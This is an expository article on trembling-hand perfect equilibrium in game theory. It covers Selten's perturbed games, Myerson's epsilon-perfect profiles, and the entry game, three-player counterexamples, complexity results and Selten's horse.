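# Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium and the epsilon-perfect model

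## Nash equilibria that depend on nobody ever making a mistake

Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. A solution concept is a rule for predicting how players will play a game. The best-known is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing course alone. In 1975 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter rule that keeps only the Nash equilibria that survive when every player may, with a small probability, make a mistake. The mistake is called a "tremble", as if the player's hand slipped and took the wrong option. Selten let the probability of a tremble shrink to zero. In 2023 Jacob Goeree and Bernardo García-Pola proposed keeping it above zero, because people playing games in the laboratory often stray far from the Nash prediction.

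Both ideas start from a defect in Nash equilibrium, which a game with two players and two options each is enough to show.

### Strategies, best replies and dominance

A game in strategic form (also called normal form) lists the players, each player's available strategies, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. The players choose simultaneously and independently. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, whatever the player's reasons.

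Players may also randomise. A pure strategy is one of the listed options, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over them. As van Damme explains in *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), one can read a mixed strategy as a player's deliberate coin toss or as the other players' estimate of what that player will do. A player's expected payoff is the average of that player's payoffs over all combinations of pure strategies, weighted by how likely each combination is. Because the players choose independently, the weight of a combination a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is a product of individual probabilities:

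uᵢ(s) = Σₐ s₁(a₁) · s₂(a₂) · … · sₙ(aₙ) · uᵢ(a)

A best reply is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff available against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a profile (one strategy for each player) in which every strategy is a best reply to the rest. John Nash proved in his doctoral thesis that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, though it may involve mixed strategies (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, 1994). The equilibrium is strict if each player's strategy is their only best reply. A Nash equilibrium need not be strict, so a player may have other strategies that would do exactly as well.

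Van Damme gives the usual argument for Nash equilibrium. Suppose a theory of rational play recommends one strategy to each player, and all the players know the theory. If one player could do better by ignoring the recommendation, the theory would be self-defeating. A satisfactory theory therefore has to recommend a Nash equilibrium, but it does not follow that every Nash equilibrium is worth recommending.

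The problem comes from weakly dominated strategies. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. It weakly dominates the other if it never gives a lower payoff and gives a higher one against at least one combination of the others' choices. No Nash equilibrium uses a strictly dominated strategy, because such a strategy is never a best reply. A weakly dominated strategy can be a best reply, but only if the player is certain that the others will not choose a combination against which it does worse than the strategy that dominates it.

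The set of all mixed strategies forms a shape called a simplex. With two options, a single number determines the mixed strategy, so the simplex is a line segment. With three options it is a triangle, and with four a tetrahedron. The corners are the pure strategies. Points on the boundary give at least one option zero probability. Points in the interior give every option positive probability and are called completely mixed strategies. The centroid, or middle point, is uniformly random play, where each of the K options has probability 1/K.

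*S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) applies the same picture to beliefs. It colours each point of a triangle according to which option is best for a player who expects the opponents to play that way. Some options are best across a wide region, and others only on a thin curve or at the edge.

### The entry game

A firm, the entrant, decides whether to go into a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. The incumbent can fight entry with a price war or acquiesce and share the market. Goeree and García-Pola use these payoffs, with the entrant's first in each cell:

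| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Entrant enters | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

(Enter, acquiesce) is a strict Nash equilibrium because the entrant's payoff would fall from 3 to 2 if it stayed out, and the incumbent's would fall from 1 to 0 if it fought.

(Stay out, fight) is also a Nash equilibrium. The entrant gets 2 and would get 0 if it entered, because the incumbent would fight. The incumbent gets 2 and would still get 2 if it switched to acquiescing, because its choice affects payoffs only if the entrant enters. Fighting is therefore a best reply, though acquiescing weakly dominates it.

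Let p be the probability that the entrant enters. Fighting earns the incumbent 2(1 − p) and acquiescing earns 2(1 − p) + p, so acquiescing is better by p. If there is a one in a hundred chance of entry, the incumbent expects 1.98 from fighting and 1.99 from acquiescing. Acquiescing is therefore always a best reply, and fighting is one only if the incumbent is certain that the entrant will stay out (p = 0), in which case the two tie.

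Any chance of entry rules out fighting as a best reply, because a best reply must have the highest expected payoff, however small the margin. When entry is unlikely, the margin is tiny, and a real manager might not notice a hundredth of a unit.

The entrant's strategy in this equilibrium is much less sensitive to mistakes. If the incumbent fights with probability q, entering earns 3(1 − q), which exceeds 2 only when q is below 1/3. So the entrant can seriously doubt that the incumbent will fight and still do best to stay out. The game therefore has other Nash equilibria besides the two in pure strategies, in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent fights with any probability of at least 1/3 but less than 1. These have the same weakness as the equilibrium in which the incumbent always fights, because any chance of entry, however small, makes acquiescing the incumbent's only best reply.

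Nash's thesis contains a second interpretation of equilibrium, called "mass action", which the economist Jörgen Weibull describes in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published. In this interpretation, large populations play the game repeatedly and accumulate evidence about how well each strategy does, so players don't need elaborate reasoning. But if no entrant ever enters, incumbents earn 2 whether they plan to fight or acquiesce. They get no evidence against fighting until somebody enters, perhaps by accident.

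### Moves in order, and subgame perfection

The table treats the two firms as if they chose at the same moment, but in the story the incumbent reacts after the entrant has entered. Moldovanu and Ockenfels (2016), in *The ideas of Reinhard Selten*, point out that the threat of a ruinous price war can keep the entrant away without the incumbent having to carry it out. Once the entrant is in, however, a price war would hurt the incumbent too, so an entrant who sees this should enter. Mäler called such threats "empty" in his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, which Selten shared with Nash and John Harsanyi.

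To state this objection precisely, game theorists use the extensive form, which describes a game as a tree. Each branching point belongs to a player (or to chance), the branches are the available choices, and the payoffs are at the ends. In the entry game, the entrant moves first. Staying out ends the game with payoffs (2, 2), while entering lets the incumbent choose between (0, 0) and (3, 1).

An information set is a group of decision points in the game tree that a player cannot tell apart, so the player must make the same choice at all of them. The incumbent in the entry game sees entry when it happens, so its information set contains a single point. A strategy in the extensive form specifies a choice at every one of the player's information sets, including those that play never reaches. This is why "fight" can be part of an equilibrium in which nobody fights.

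A subgame is a part of the tree that is itself a game. It starts at a single decision point, which the mover can tell apart from all others, and contains everything that follows. If it contains one point of an information set, it must contain them all. The whole game is a subgame of itself. The entry game has one other subgame, which starts after entry and consists of the incumbent's choice between 0 and 1.

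An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In his Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames*, Selten (1994) calls this the simplest refinement of Nash equilibrium. A refinement is a stricter definition that rules out some of the equilibria. Subgame perfection rules out (stay out, fight), because fighting is not a best reply in the subgame after entry, and keeps (enter, acquiesce). When every player always knows all earlier moves, one can find the subgame perfect equilibria by backward induction, solving the last decisions first and working towards the start. Every finite game in extensive form has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium.

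According to van Damme, the Nash condition misses the problem because it tests a strategy only from the start of the game. A strategy that is optimal from there must also be optimal at every information set that play reaches with positive probability. At the others it can prescribe any choice, however bad for the player, because a choice that never arises doesn't affect the player's expected payoff. Subgame perfection extends the test to unreached parts of the tree.

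Subgame perfection can also give counterintuitive predictions, as Selten showed in 1978 with the chain-store paradox. An incumbent owns stores in many towns and faces a different potential entrant in each, one after another, with everyone able to see what happened before. In the last town there are no later entrants to deter, so the incumbent accepts entry. Entrants can work this out, so fighting in the second-last town deters nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Subgame perfection therefore predicts that entrants will enter every town and the incumbent will never fight. Most people expect the incumbent to fight early on to deter later entrants, and Selten concluded that a theory of perfect rationality may have limited relevance for actual behaviour.

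The prediction is hard to accept partly because it requires an entrant who has watched the incumbent fight in town after town to keep believing that it will acquiesce next time. Van Damme reports a long dispute over whether that belief makes sense. The game theorist Philip Reny argued that a theory of rational behaviour must allow for irrational behaviour, a conclusion close to the one Selten had reached in 1975. Robert Aumann disagreed and set out to prove that common knowledge of rationality does imply backward induction when all earlier moves are known.

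### Why "perfect" was premature

In *Biographical*, his note for the Nobel Foundation, Selten recalls running experiments in the early 1960s on a market with few sellers and "demand inertia". The full model was too hard to analyse, so he solved a simplified version and found a natural equilibrium. But the game had many other equilibria, and he defined subgame perfection to describe what distinguished the one he had found. He published the paper in German in 1965 and did not suspect that people would later cite it almost exclusively for that definition.

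At the time he called such equilibria simply "perfect". He used the concept again in a 1973 paper in which firms first decide whether to join cartel negotiations, then bargain over quotas, and finally set their output. According to Selten's summary, subgame perfection and some further selection criteria, such as symmetry, together imply that up to four competitors always form a cartel, while six or more do so with a probability below 2%.

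By then he knew that the definition had a gap. It applies its test only where a subgame begins, and an unreached information set need not begin one. An adaptation of one of van Damme's examples makes the gap visible. Let the entrant choose between a strong and a weak product:

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Enters with strong product | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
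| Enters with weak product | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Suppose first that the entrant decides whether to enter and the incumbent sees the decision. If the entrant enters, it chooses its product at the same time as the incumbent chooses its response. A subgame therefore starts after entry. Its only equilibrium is (strong, acquiesce), so the entrant enters and earns 3.

Now suppose that the entrant picks one of the three rows in a single move, and that the incumbent sees that entry has occurred but not with which product. The incumbent's information set holds two points, and no subgame can start at either of them. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect, including the one in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight. Fighting still lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1 whichever product it faces, so the threat is as empty as before. Subgame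 perfection no longer rules it out only because the tree arranges the entrant's decisions differently.

Selten (1974) addressed the gap in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, a working paper of the Institute of Mathematical Economics in Bielefeld, using a three-player game as his own example. The journal article (Selten 1975) has the same title. In the abstract, Selten concedes that his 1965 definition "does not remove all difficulties" in unreached parts of a game, and that his earlier use of the word "perfect" was "premature". He renamed the old notion "subgame perfect" and kept "perfect" for a new one, based on small probabilities of error that make every information set reachable. Every perfect equilibrium in the new sense is subgame perfect, but the converse is not true. He also proved that a perfect equilibrium exists in every finite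 extensive game with perfect recall, meaning one in which no player forgets what they once knew or did.

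## Selten's definition and what it rules out

In the entry game, fighting is a best reply only for an incumbent who is certain that nobody will enter. Selten's 1975 definition rules out that certainty by giving every option some small chance of being chosen by mistake. Perfectly rational players would not make mistakes, but Selten argued that one can treat "complete rationality as a limiting case of incomplete rationality" (quoted in van Damme 1991, *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*).

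### The perturbed game

Suppose that whenever player i acts, there is a small probability δᵢ of what Selten calls "momentary insanity". During such a lapse, some psychological mechanism picks option a with probability σᵢ(a). Selten leaves the mechanism unspecified, except that it gives every option a positive probability. The lapses of different players are independent, and δᵢ does not depend on what the player meant to do. A player who intends the mixed strategy sᵢ then plays option a with probability

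(1 − δᵢ) · sᵢ(a) + δᵢ · σᵢ(a)

Whatever player i intends, the probability of playing option a is at least δᵢσᵢ(a). The psychology therefore matters only through these minimum probabilities, ηᵢ(a) = δᵢσᵢ(a). A perturbed game has the same players and payoffs as the original game, but each player i must play every option a with probability at least ηᵢ(a). Each minimum is positive, and a player's minimums add up to less than 1, so the player still has some choice.

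Geometrically, the minimum probabilities shrink each player's set of mixed strategies from the full simplex to a smaller one inside it. With three options and a minimum of 0.1 for each, the corners of the smaller triangle are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). At each corner, the player uses one option as often as the minimums allow.

A Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game is a profile in which each player does as well as possible within these limits. Any option that earns less than another must have exactly its minimum probability, since the player could otherwise gain by moving some probability to the better option.

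A profile s is a perfect equilibrium of the original game if it is the limit of Nash equilibria, one from each game in some sequence of perturbed games whose minimum probabilities all go to zero.

In the entry game, the minimum probabilities force the entrant to enter with positive probability, so the incumbent does better to acquiesce and fights only with the minimum probability. Once that minimum is below 1/3, entering earns the entrant more than staying out, so the entrant enters with the highest probability allowed. The perturbed game therefore has only one equilibrium. If every minimum is 1/100, the entrant enters with probability 0.99 and the incumbent acquiesces with probability 0.99. As the minimum probabilities shrink to zero, the equilibrium approaches (enter, acquiesce), which is the only perfect equilibrium. This rules out (stay out, fight) and the mixed equilibria in which the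 entrant stays out.

The definition also works in the single-move version of the game with two products, where subgame perfection failed. Any chance of entry again makes acquiescing the incumbent's only best reply. The entrant then does best with the strong product, so (strong, acquiesce) is the only perfect equilibrium, and the result no longer depends on how the tree arranges the entrant's decisions.

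### Two other forms of the definition

Minimum probabilities can be awkward to work with, and there are two other ways to define the same set of equilibria. Roger Myerson's *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978) gives one of them and also proposes a stricter concept than Selten's. An epsilon-perfect profile is a completely mixed profile in which every option that is not a best reply has probability at most ε. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero.

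Myerson's condition caps the probability of each inferior option, whereas an equilibrium of a perturbed game fixes that probability at an exact value. For example, if the entrant enters with probability 0.95 and the incumbent acquiesces with probability 0.98, the profile is epsilon-perfect for ε = 0.05, even though the two firms make mistakes at different rates. Many authors call these profiles "epsilon-perfect equilibria". The name is misleading because the profiles need not be Nash equilibria of the original game, as McDonald and Wagner point out in a paper on computing perfect equilibria.

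The remaining form of the definition is usually the easiest to use in proofs. A profile s is perfect if some sequence of completely mixed profiles s¹, s², s³, … converges to s, and each player's strategy in s is a best reply to every profile in the sequence. Here each player's intended strategy must be optimal against opponents who tremble.

We can prove that the three forms are equivalent by showing that each implies the next and the last implies the first, starting with Selten's perturbed games. In an equilibrium of a perturbed game, every inferior option has its minimum probability, so the equilibrium is an epsilon-perfect profile with ε equal to the largest of the minimum probabilities. As the minimum probabilities go to zero, ε does too. Every limit of equilibria of perturbed games is therefore also a limit of Myerson's epsilon-perfect profiles.

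Suppose a sequence of Myerson's profiles converges to s as ε goes to zero, and s gives some option a probability of 0.2. Late in the sequence, the option's probability is close to 0.2 and therefore above ε, so the option must be a best reply. The same is true of every other option that s uses. Because there are finitely many of them, they are all best replies to every profile from some point on. Discarding the profiles before that point leaves a sequence that shows s satisfies the best-reply form.

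The last step starts with completely mixed profiles sᵏ that converge to s, with s a best reply to each of them. Each sᵏ is used to define a perturbed game. If s does not use an option, the option's minimum probability is its probability in sᵏ, which goes to zero as sᵏ approaches s. If s does use the option, the minimum is 1/k times its probability in sᵏ, starting from k = 2. Only options that s uses are then above their minimum in sᵏ, and these are best replies to sᵏ. So sᵏ is an equilibrium of the perturbed game, and since all the minimum probabilities go to zero, s is perfect in Selten's original sense.

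### One sequence of trembles is enough

Every form of the definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists, so an equilibrium can be perfect even if most ways of trembling would eliminate it.

Changing one number in the game with two products shows how much this allows. Suppose that the incumbent earns 2, instead of 0, if it fights an entrant with a weak product:

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent acquiesces |
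|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Enters with strong product | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Enters with weak product | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

(Strong, acquiesce) is still a perfect equilibrium, but now (stay out, fight) is too. Suppose the entrant means to stay out but enters by mistake with a strong product with probability t and with a weak product with probability w. The incumbent's expected payoff from these mistakes is 2w if it fights and t + w if it acquiesces, so fighting is better when w is greater than t. One sequence of mistakes in which weak entry is always more likely than strong entry is enough to justify the incumbent's plan, even though fighting would be a bad choice if strong entry were always more likely.

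It is hard to accept that a rational entrant would choose the weak product by mistake more often than the strong one, because the weak product earns 0 against either response and the strong product earns at least 1. Myerson introduced a stricter concept, proper equilibrium, to address this kind of objection.

A strict equilibrium is perfect whichever sequence of trembles is used to test it. Expected payoffs change continuously with the other players' probabilities, so each player's strategy is still a best response when the others tremble by a small enough amount. An equilibrium in completely mixed strategies is also perfect, because the equilibrium itself can be used as every member of the sequence.

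### Why every game has a perfect equilibrium

For finite games in strategic form, the proof that a perfect equilibrium always exists has three steps.

The first step is to show that each perturbed game has an equilibrium. Van Damme proves this with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, but Nash's theorem also works if we treat the perturbed game as an ordinary game whose pure strategies are the corners of the smaller simplexes. A player with three options has three corners, and the payoff for each combination of corners is the expected payoff in the original game. The mixtures of a player's corners are exactly the points of that player's smaller simplex. Nash's theorem guarantees that this ordinary game has an equilibrium, which is therefore also an equilibrium of the perturbed game.

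Next, we let the minimum probabilities shrink to zero and pick one equilibrium from each perturbed game. The resulting infinite sequence of profiles may not converge. But the set of all mixed-strategy profiles is closed and bounded, so by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem the sequence has a subsequence that converges. The limit of that subsequence is a perfect equilibrium by definition.

The limit is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Suppose player i uses option a in the limit. Far enough along the subsequence, the probability of a exceeds its minimum, so a earns at least as much as any other option against the other players' strategies at that stage. Expected payoffs are continuous, so this weak inequality also holds in the limit. Every option that a player uses in the limit is therefore a best reply.

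The argument proves slightly more than existence. Any sequence of minimum probabilities fixed in advance, such as one in which all mistakes are equally likely, supports at least one perfect equilibrium. Different sequences may support different equilibria.

### No weakly dominated strategies

A perfect equilibrium never contains a weakly dominated strategy. Suppose that strategy t weakly dominates strategy s for player i. When the others play completely mixed strategies, every combination has positive probability, because it is a product of positive numbers. The expected advantage of t over s is then

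Σ (probability of the combination) × (payoff of t − payoff of s)

Because t weakly dominates s, no term in this sum is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive. Therefore s is not a best reply to any completely mixed profile, and the best-reply form of the definition excludes it. This argument generalizes the one that ruled out fighting in the entry game.

Avoiding weakly dominated strategies is usually sensible, but it can be costly to everyone. György Dán's lecture slides, *Computational Game Theory* (2025), contain this game:

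| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| M | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

The Nash equilibria in pure strategies are (T, L), (M, C) and (B, R). For the row player, M weakly dominates both T and B, and for the column player, C weakly dominates both L and R. So only (M, C) is perfect, although it gives each player 1 and (B, R) would give each player 2. (B, R) is not perfect because the row player also earns 2 from M, and if there is a 1% chance that the column player chooses C, M earns 1.99 against 1.98 for B. The same is true for the column player. In practice, people may not give up the better outcome for a gain of 0.01.

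All of these examples contain ties, and without ties the definition would rule out very little. Van Damme describes a theorem, published by Harsanyi in 1973, that every equilibrium of almost every strategic-form game is "regular". ("Almost every" means that if one drew all the payoffs at random from a continuous distribution, the chance of an exception would be zero.) Slightly changing the payoffs moves a regular equilibrium slightly and does not make it disappear. If we treat the corners of a perturbed game as its pure strategies, the game has the same table as the original with slightly different payoffs. A regular equilibrium therefore has an equilibrium of the perturbed game close to it, however the players tremble, and so it is perfect.

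Tables from game trees are different because the tree creates ties. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent's plan has no effect, so the two cells in that row must be identical. Van Damme notes that any nontrivial game tree produces a table of this exceptional kind. Perfection therefore matters most for the games Selten had in mind, in which play may never reach some moves.

### With two players, dominance is the whole story

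The converse is also true in two-player games. If a Nash equilibrium contains no weakly dominated strategy, it is perfect, so one can find the perfect equilibria without considering trembles.

The proof first shows that an undominated strategy s₁ is a best reply to some completely mixed strategy of the opponent. Each alternative strategy r gives a list of player 1's gains from using r instead of s₁, with one entry for each of the opponent's options. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per option, and the points form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Since s₁ is undominated, no list consists only of gains and zeros with at least one actual gain. The separating hyperplane theorem then provides a weight for each of the opponent's options such that no alternative has a positive weighted sum of gains. Because the points form a polytope, one can choose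 weights that are all strictly positive. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are a completely mixed strategy t₂, and no alternative does better than s₁ against it.

Now let (s₁, s₂) be an undominated Nash equilibrium, and let player 2 tremble towards t₂:

s₂ᵏ = (1 − 1/k) · s₂ + (1/k) · t₂

For k ≥ 2, this strategy is completely mixed, and it converges to s₂ as k grows. Player 1's strategy s₁ is a best reply to s₂, because the profile is a Nash equilibrium, and also to t₂. Player 1's expected payoff against the mixture is the weighted average of the payoffs against s₂ and t₂, so s₁ is also a best reply to the mixture. The same construction works for player 2, so the equilibrium satisfies the best-reply form.

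The theorem explains why changing one payoff made (stay out, fight) perfect in the game with two products. Once fighting earned more than acquiescing against a weak product, acquiescing no longer dominated fighting.

### Why the theorem fails with three players

With three players, the weights from the separating hyperplane apply to combinations of the options of player 1's two opponents, who may not be able to produce these weights by choosing independently. Van Damme gives the accurate general statement that a strategy is undominated if and only if it is a best reply to a completely mixed correlated strategy of the opponents, meaning a joint distribution in which one opponent's choice may depend on the other's.

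Even if player 1's strategy is a best reply to independent opponents, the averaging step in the two-player proof can also produce a pattern of trembles that independent players cannot. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether both opponents go left or both go right. Each of the two profiles is independent, since nobody randomises, but in the mixture the opponents' choices always match. If each opponent tossed their own coin, the choices would match only half the time.

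A small game is enough to make the theorem fail. Players 2 and 3 each choose between "keep", which always earns them 1, and "slip", which always earns them 0. Player 1 chooses between A and B, with these payoffs to player 1:

| | Both keep | Only player 2 slips | Only player 3 slips | Both slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(B, keep, keep) is a Nash equilibrium, since player 1 earns 1 from either option when the others keep. B is undominated, because it is better than A when both opponents slip, and "keep" is obviously undominated too. But the equilibrium is not perfect. If player 2 slips with probability x and player 3 slips independently with probability y, A earns more than B by

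x(1 − y) + y(1 − x) − xy = x + y − 3xy

This is positive for all small positive x and y. If each opponent slips with probability 0.01, exactly one slips with probability 0.0198, and both slip with probability 0.0001. The only perfect equilibrium is (A, keep, keep).

The two-player argument breaks down because Selten's definition requires the opponents to slip independently. B is a best reply to careful opponents, who both keep, and also to careless opponents, who each slip independently with probability 0.9. Against the careless opponents, B earns 0.82 and A earns 0.19. If a single draw selects the careful opponents 99% of the time and the careless ones 1% of the time, both slip with probability 0.0081 and exactly one slips with probability 0.0018, so B is better. If each opponent instead slips independently with probability 0.009, exactly one slips with probability about 0.018 and both slip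 with probability about 0.00008, so A is better.

So with three or more players, assuming that trembles are independent affects which equilibria the definition excludes. If both opponents could slip for a common reason, such as a power cut, B would be a reasonable choice, and the definition would exclude an equilibrium for the wrong reason.

### The cost of checking

Independence also makes it much harder to check whether a given equilibrium is perfect. With two players, one needs to check only that neither strategy is weakly dominated, which takes one linear program for each player. For player 1, the program looks for the mixed strategy r that maximises the total gain over s₁, added up over all the opponent's options b, subject to

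u₁(r, b) ≥ u₁(s₁, b) for every b

If the maximum is zero, s₁ is undominated. A computer can solve such programs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the table.

With three players, the problem is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can verify quickly, and no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = NP. Miltersen (2008) gave a short proof in *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard*, based on the minmax value of a three-player game. The minmax value is the lowest expected payoff to which players 2 and 3 can hold player 1 if they randomise independently and player 1 plays a best response. Computer scientists already knew that deciding whether this value is above or below a given number r is NP-hard, even approximately.

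Miltersen's construction takes a three-player game G and gives each player the extra option of opting out. Players 2 and 3 now always earn 0. Player 1 earns r if anybody opts out, and otherwise earns the same as in G. All three opting out is a Nash equilibrium, since no player can change any payoff alone. Player 1's choice matters only if players 2 and 3 both fail to opt out by mistake, in which case their trembles act as a pair of independent mixed strategies in G. If player 1's minmax value in G is below r, the other two can tremble in a way that holds player 1 below r in G, which justifies opting out. If it is above r, player 1 can earn more than r in G against any independent trembles, so opting out is never a best reply. A fast way to decide whether the equilibrium is perfect would therefore give a fast way to compare the minmax value with r.

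The problem would be much easier if players 2 and 3 could coordinate their mistakes, because they would then act as a single opponent and linear programming would give the answer. Suppose players 2 and 3 each pick 0 or 1 in G, and player 1 wins 1 by correctly guessing whether they picked two zeros, two ones or one of each. If they coordinate, they can make the three results equally likely and hold player 1's expected payoff to 1/3, but if they choose independently, they can only hold it to 4/9, when each picks 1 with probability 1/3. For r = 0.4, which lies between these values, Miltersen's construction produces another undominated equilibrium that is not perfect.

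In *The Computational Complexity of Trembling Hand Perfection and Other Equilibrium Refinements*, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen (2010) showed that checking whether an equilibrium is perfect is also at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number. They extended their results to several related concepts, including proper equilibrium. According to the compendium *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), Hansen showed in 2019 that for pure equilibria of three-player games, the problem is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

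Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, proved that deciding whether a given pure equilibrium is perfect is NP-hard in three-player games, even when all players always receive the same payoff. Finding some perfect equilibrium of such a game is easy, however. One computes the payoff table of the perturbed game for very small trembles and picks the cell with the highest common payoff, from which no player can gain by moving. Checking a given equilibrium is hard because it means searching through all possible patterns of trembles.

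Miltersen suggests that the difficulty of checking whether an equilibrium is perfect may be a deficiency of the solution concept. This difficulty does weaken the idea that players could confirm for themselves that a recommended equilibrium is perfect, at least in large games. But these results concern the worst case as payoff tables grow, and a three-player game with two or three options each can usually be checked by hand.

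In general games, finding a perfect equilibrium is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Hansen and Nie (2026) summarise the known results in *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria*. If a game has two players with directly opposed interests, linear programming finds a perfect equilibrium in polynomial time. For other two-player games, the problem belongs to PPAD, the same complexity class as finding a Nash equilibrium. With three or more players, exact equilibria may involve irrational probabilities, so the natural task is to approximate one to within a chosen distance. Etessami, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium*, proved that an efficient method for approximating Nash equilibria would also give one for perfect equilibria.

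Their proof replaces the limit with a single, extremely small ε. When ε is below a threshold that depends on the size of the game, every epsilon-perfect profile lies within the chosen distance of a perfect equilibrium. The threshold is doubly exponentially small, so writing it out could take exponentially many digits. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that precision of this order can be necessary even when three players share the same payoffs. Solving a game once with trembles of, say, a millionth therefore does not reliably find its perfect equilibria, although it works in the entry game.

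## Perfection in games played move by move

A player in a game tree may move more than once, so the definition of a tremble must specify whether it replaces the player's whole plan or only a single move. The two definitions can select different equilibria, and neither is stricter than the other.

### Selten's horse

Selten's example has three players with at most one move each. Game theorists call it Selten's horse, a name that goes back to Ken Binmore. Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten describe the rules in *Taming selten's horse with impulse response*.

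Each player chooses between left and right. Player 1 moves first. If player 1 goes left, the turn passes to player 3. If player 1 goes right, player 2 moves, and can either end the game by going right or pass the turn to player 3 by going left. So player 3 moves only if somebody has gone left, but does not see who. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3, in that order, are:

| | Player 3 goes left | Player 3 goes right |
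|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes left | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Player 1 goes right, player 2 goes left | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |
| Players 1 and 2 both go right | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities that the three players go right. Player 3 has to guess who went left. Going right earns 2 if it was player 1, going left earns 1 if it was player 2, and a wrong guess earns nothing. Player 3 therefore prefers to go right when

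2(1 − p₁) > p₁(1 − p₂)

Player 2 earns 1 by going right and expects 4p₃ from going left, so player 2 prefers left when p₃ is above 1/4. Player 1 expects 3p₃ from going left and p₂ + 4(1 − p₂)p₃ from going right.

Suppose player 1 always goes left. Player 3 then goes right, and player 1 earns 3. If player 2 plans to go right with probability p₂, player 1 would expect to earn 4 − 3p₂ by going right, which is no better than 3 as long as p₂ is at least 1/3. This gives one family of equilibria, all with payoffs (3, 2, 2).

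Now suppose player 1 always goes right. If player 2 ever went left, player 3 would guess correctly and go left too, leaving player 2 with 0 instead of 1. So player 2 goes right and player 3 never moves. Player 3's plan still matters, because player 2 would go left if p₃ were above 1/4. In the other family of equilibria, then, players 1 and 2 go right and player 3 plans to go right with probability at most 1/4, giving payoffs (1, 1, 1).

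Player 1 never randomises in equilibrium. If p₃ is above 1/4, player 2 goes left, and player 1 gets 3p₃ from going left and 4p₃ from going right. If p₃ is 1/4 or less, player 1 gets at most 3/4 from going left and 1 from going right. Going right is better in both cases, so there are no other equilibria.

The problem with the (3, 2, 2) equilibria is player 2's plan to go right. Since player 3 will go right, player 2 would earn 4 by going left and only 1 by going right, if player 2 ever got to move. The plan doesn't lower player 2's payoff only because player 1 never provides that chance. Yet the equilibria depend on the plan, since player 1 would go right and earn 4 if player 2 were going to go left.

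Subgame perfection does not rule out any Nash equilibrium here, because the game has no subgame except itself. A subgame starting at player 2's decision would have to include player 3's move after player 2 goes left. But player 3 cannot tell that point from the one after player 1 goes left, which lies outside the subgame. Weak dominance doesn't help either. Going right is player 2's better choice if player 1 goes right and player 3 goes left, so it is not weakly dominated, and a similar check shows the same for the strategies of players 1 and 3.

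All three players prefer (3, 2, 2) to (1, 1, 1), and Neugebauer and colleagues found that players in the laboratory reach (3, 2, 2) more often.

### Solving the horse with trembles

Suppose every player must choose each direction with probability at least ε, where ε is the same for everyone and below 1/4. Player 3's strategy then determines the rest.

If p₃ were above 1/4, player 2 would go left as often as possible. Player 1 would go right as often as possible, so nearly all of player 3's turns would follow a move by player 2. Player 3 should then go left as often as possible, which contradicts the assumption that p₃ is above 1/4.

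If p₃ were below 1/4, players 1 and 2 would both go right as often as possible, and player 3 would move only after a mistake. Player 1 makes one with probability ε. Player 2 gets to move and makes one with probability (1 − ε)ε, which is slightly less. Since player 3's payoff from a correct guess is twice as large when player 1 made the mistake, player 3 should go right as often as possible, which is another contradiction.

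So p₃ must be exactly 1/4. Player 1 then earns 1 by going right and 3/4 by going left, and goes left only with probability ε. Player 3 randomises, so both directions must pay player 3 the same:

2ε = (1 − ε)(1 − p₂)

Player 2 therefore goes left with probability 2ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.01 this is about 0.0202, roughly twice the minimum, so about half of player 2's left moves are deliberate. Player 2 is willing to make them because both directions earn 1 when p₃ = 1/4. As ε goes to zero, the equilibrium approaches the one in which players 1 and 2 go right and player 3 plans to go right with probability 1/4.

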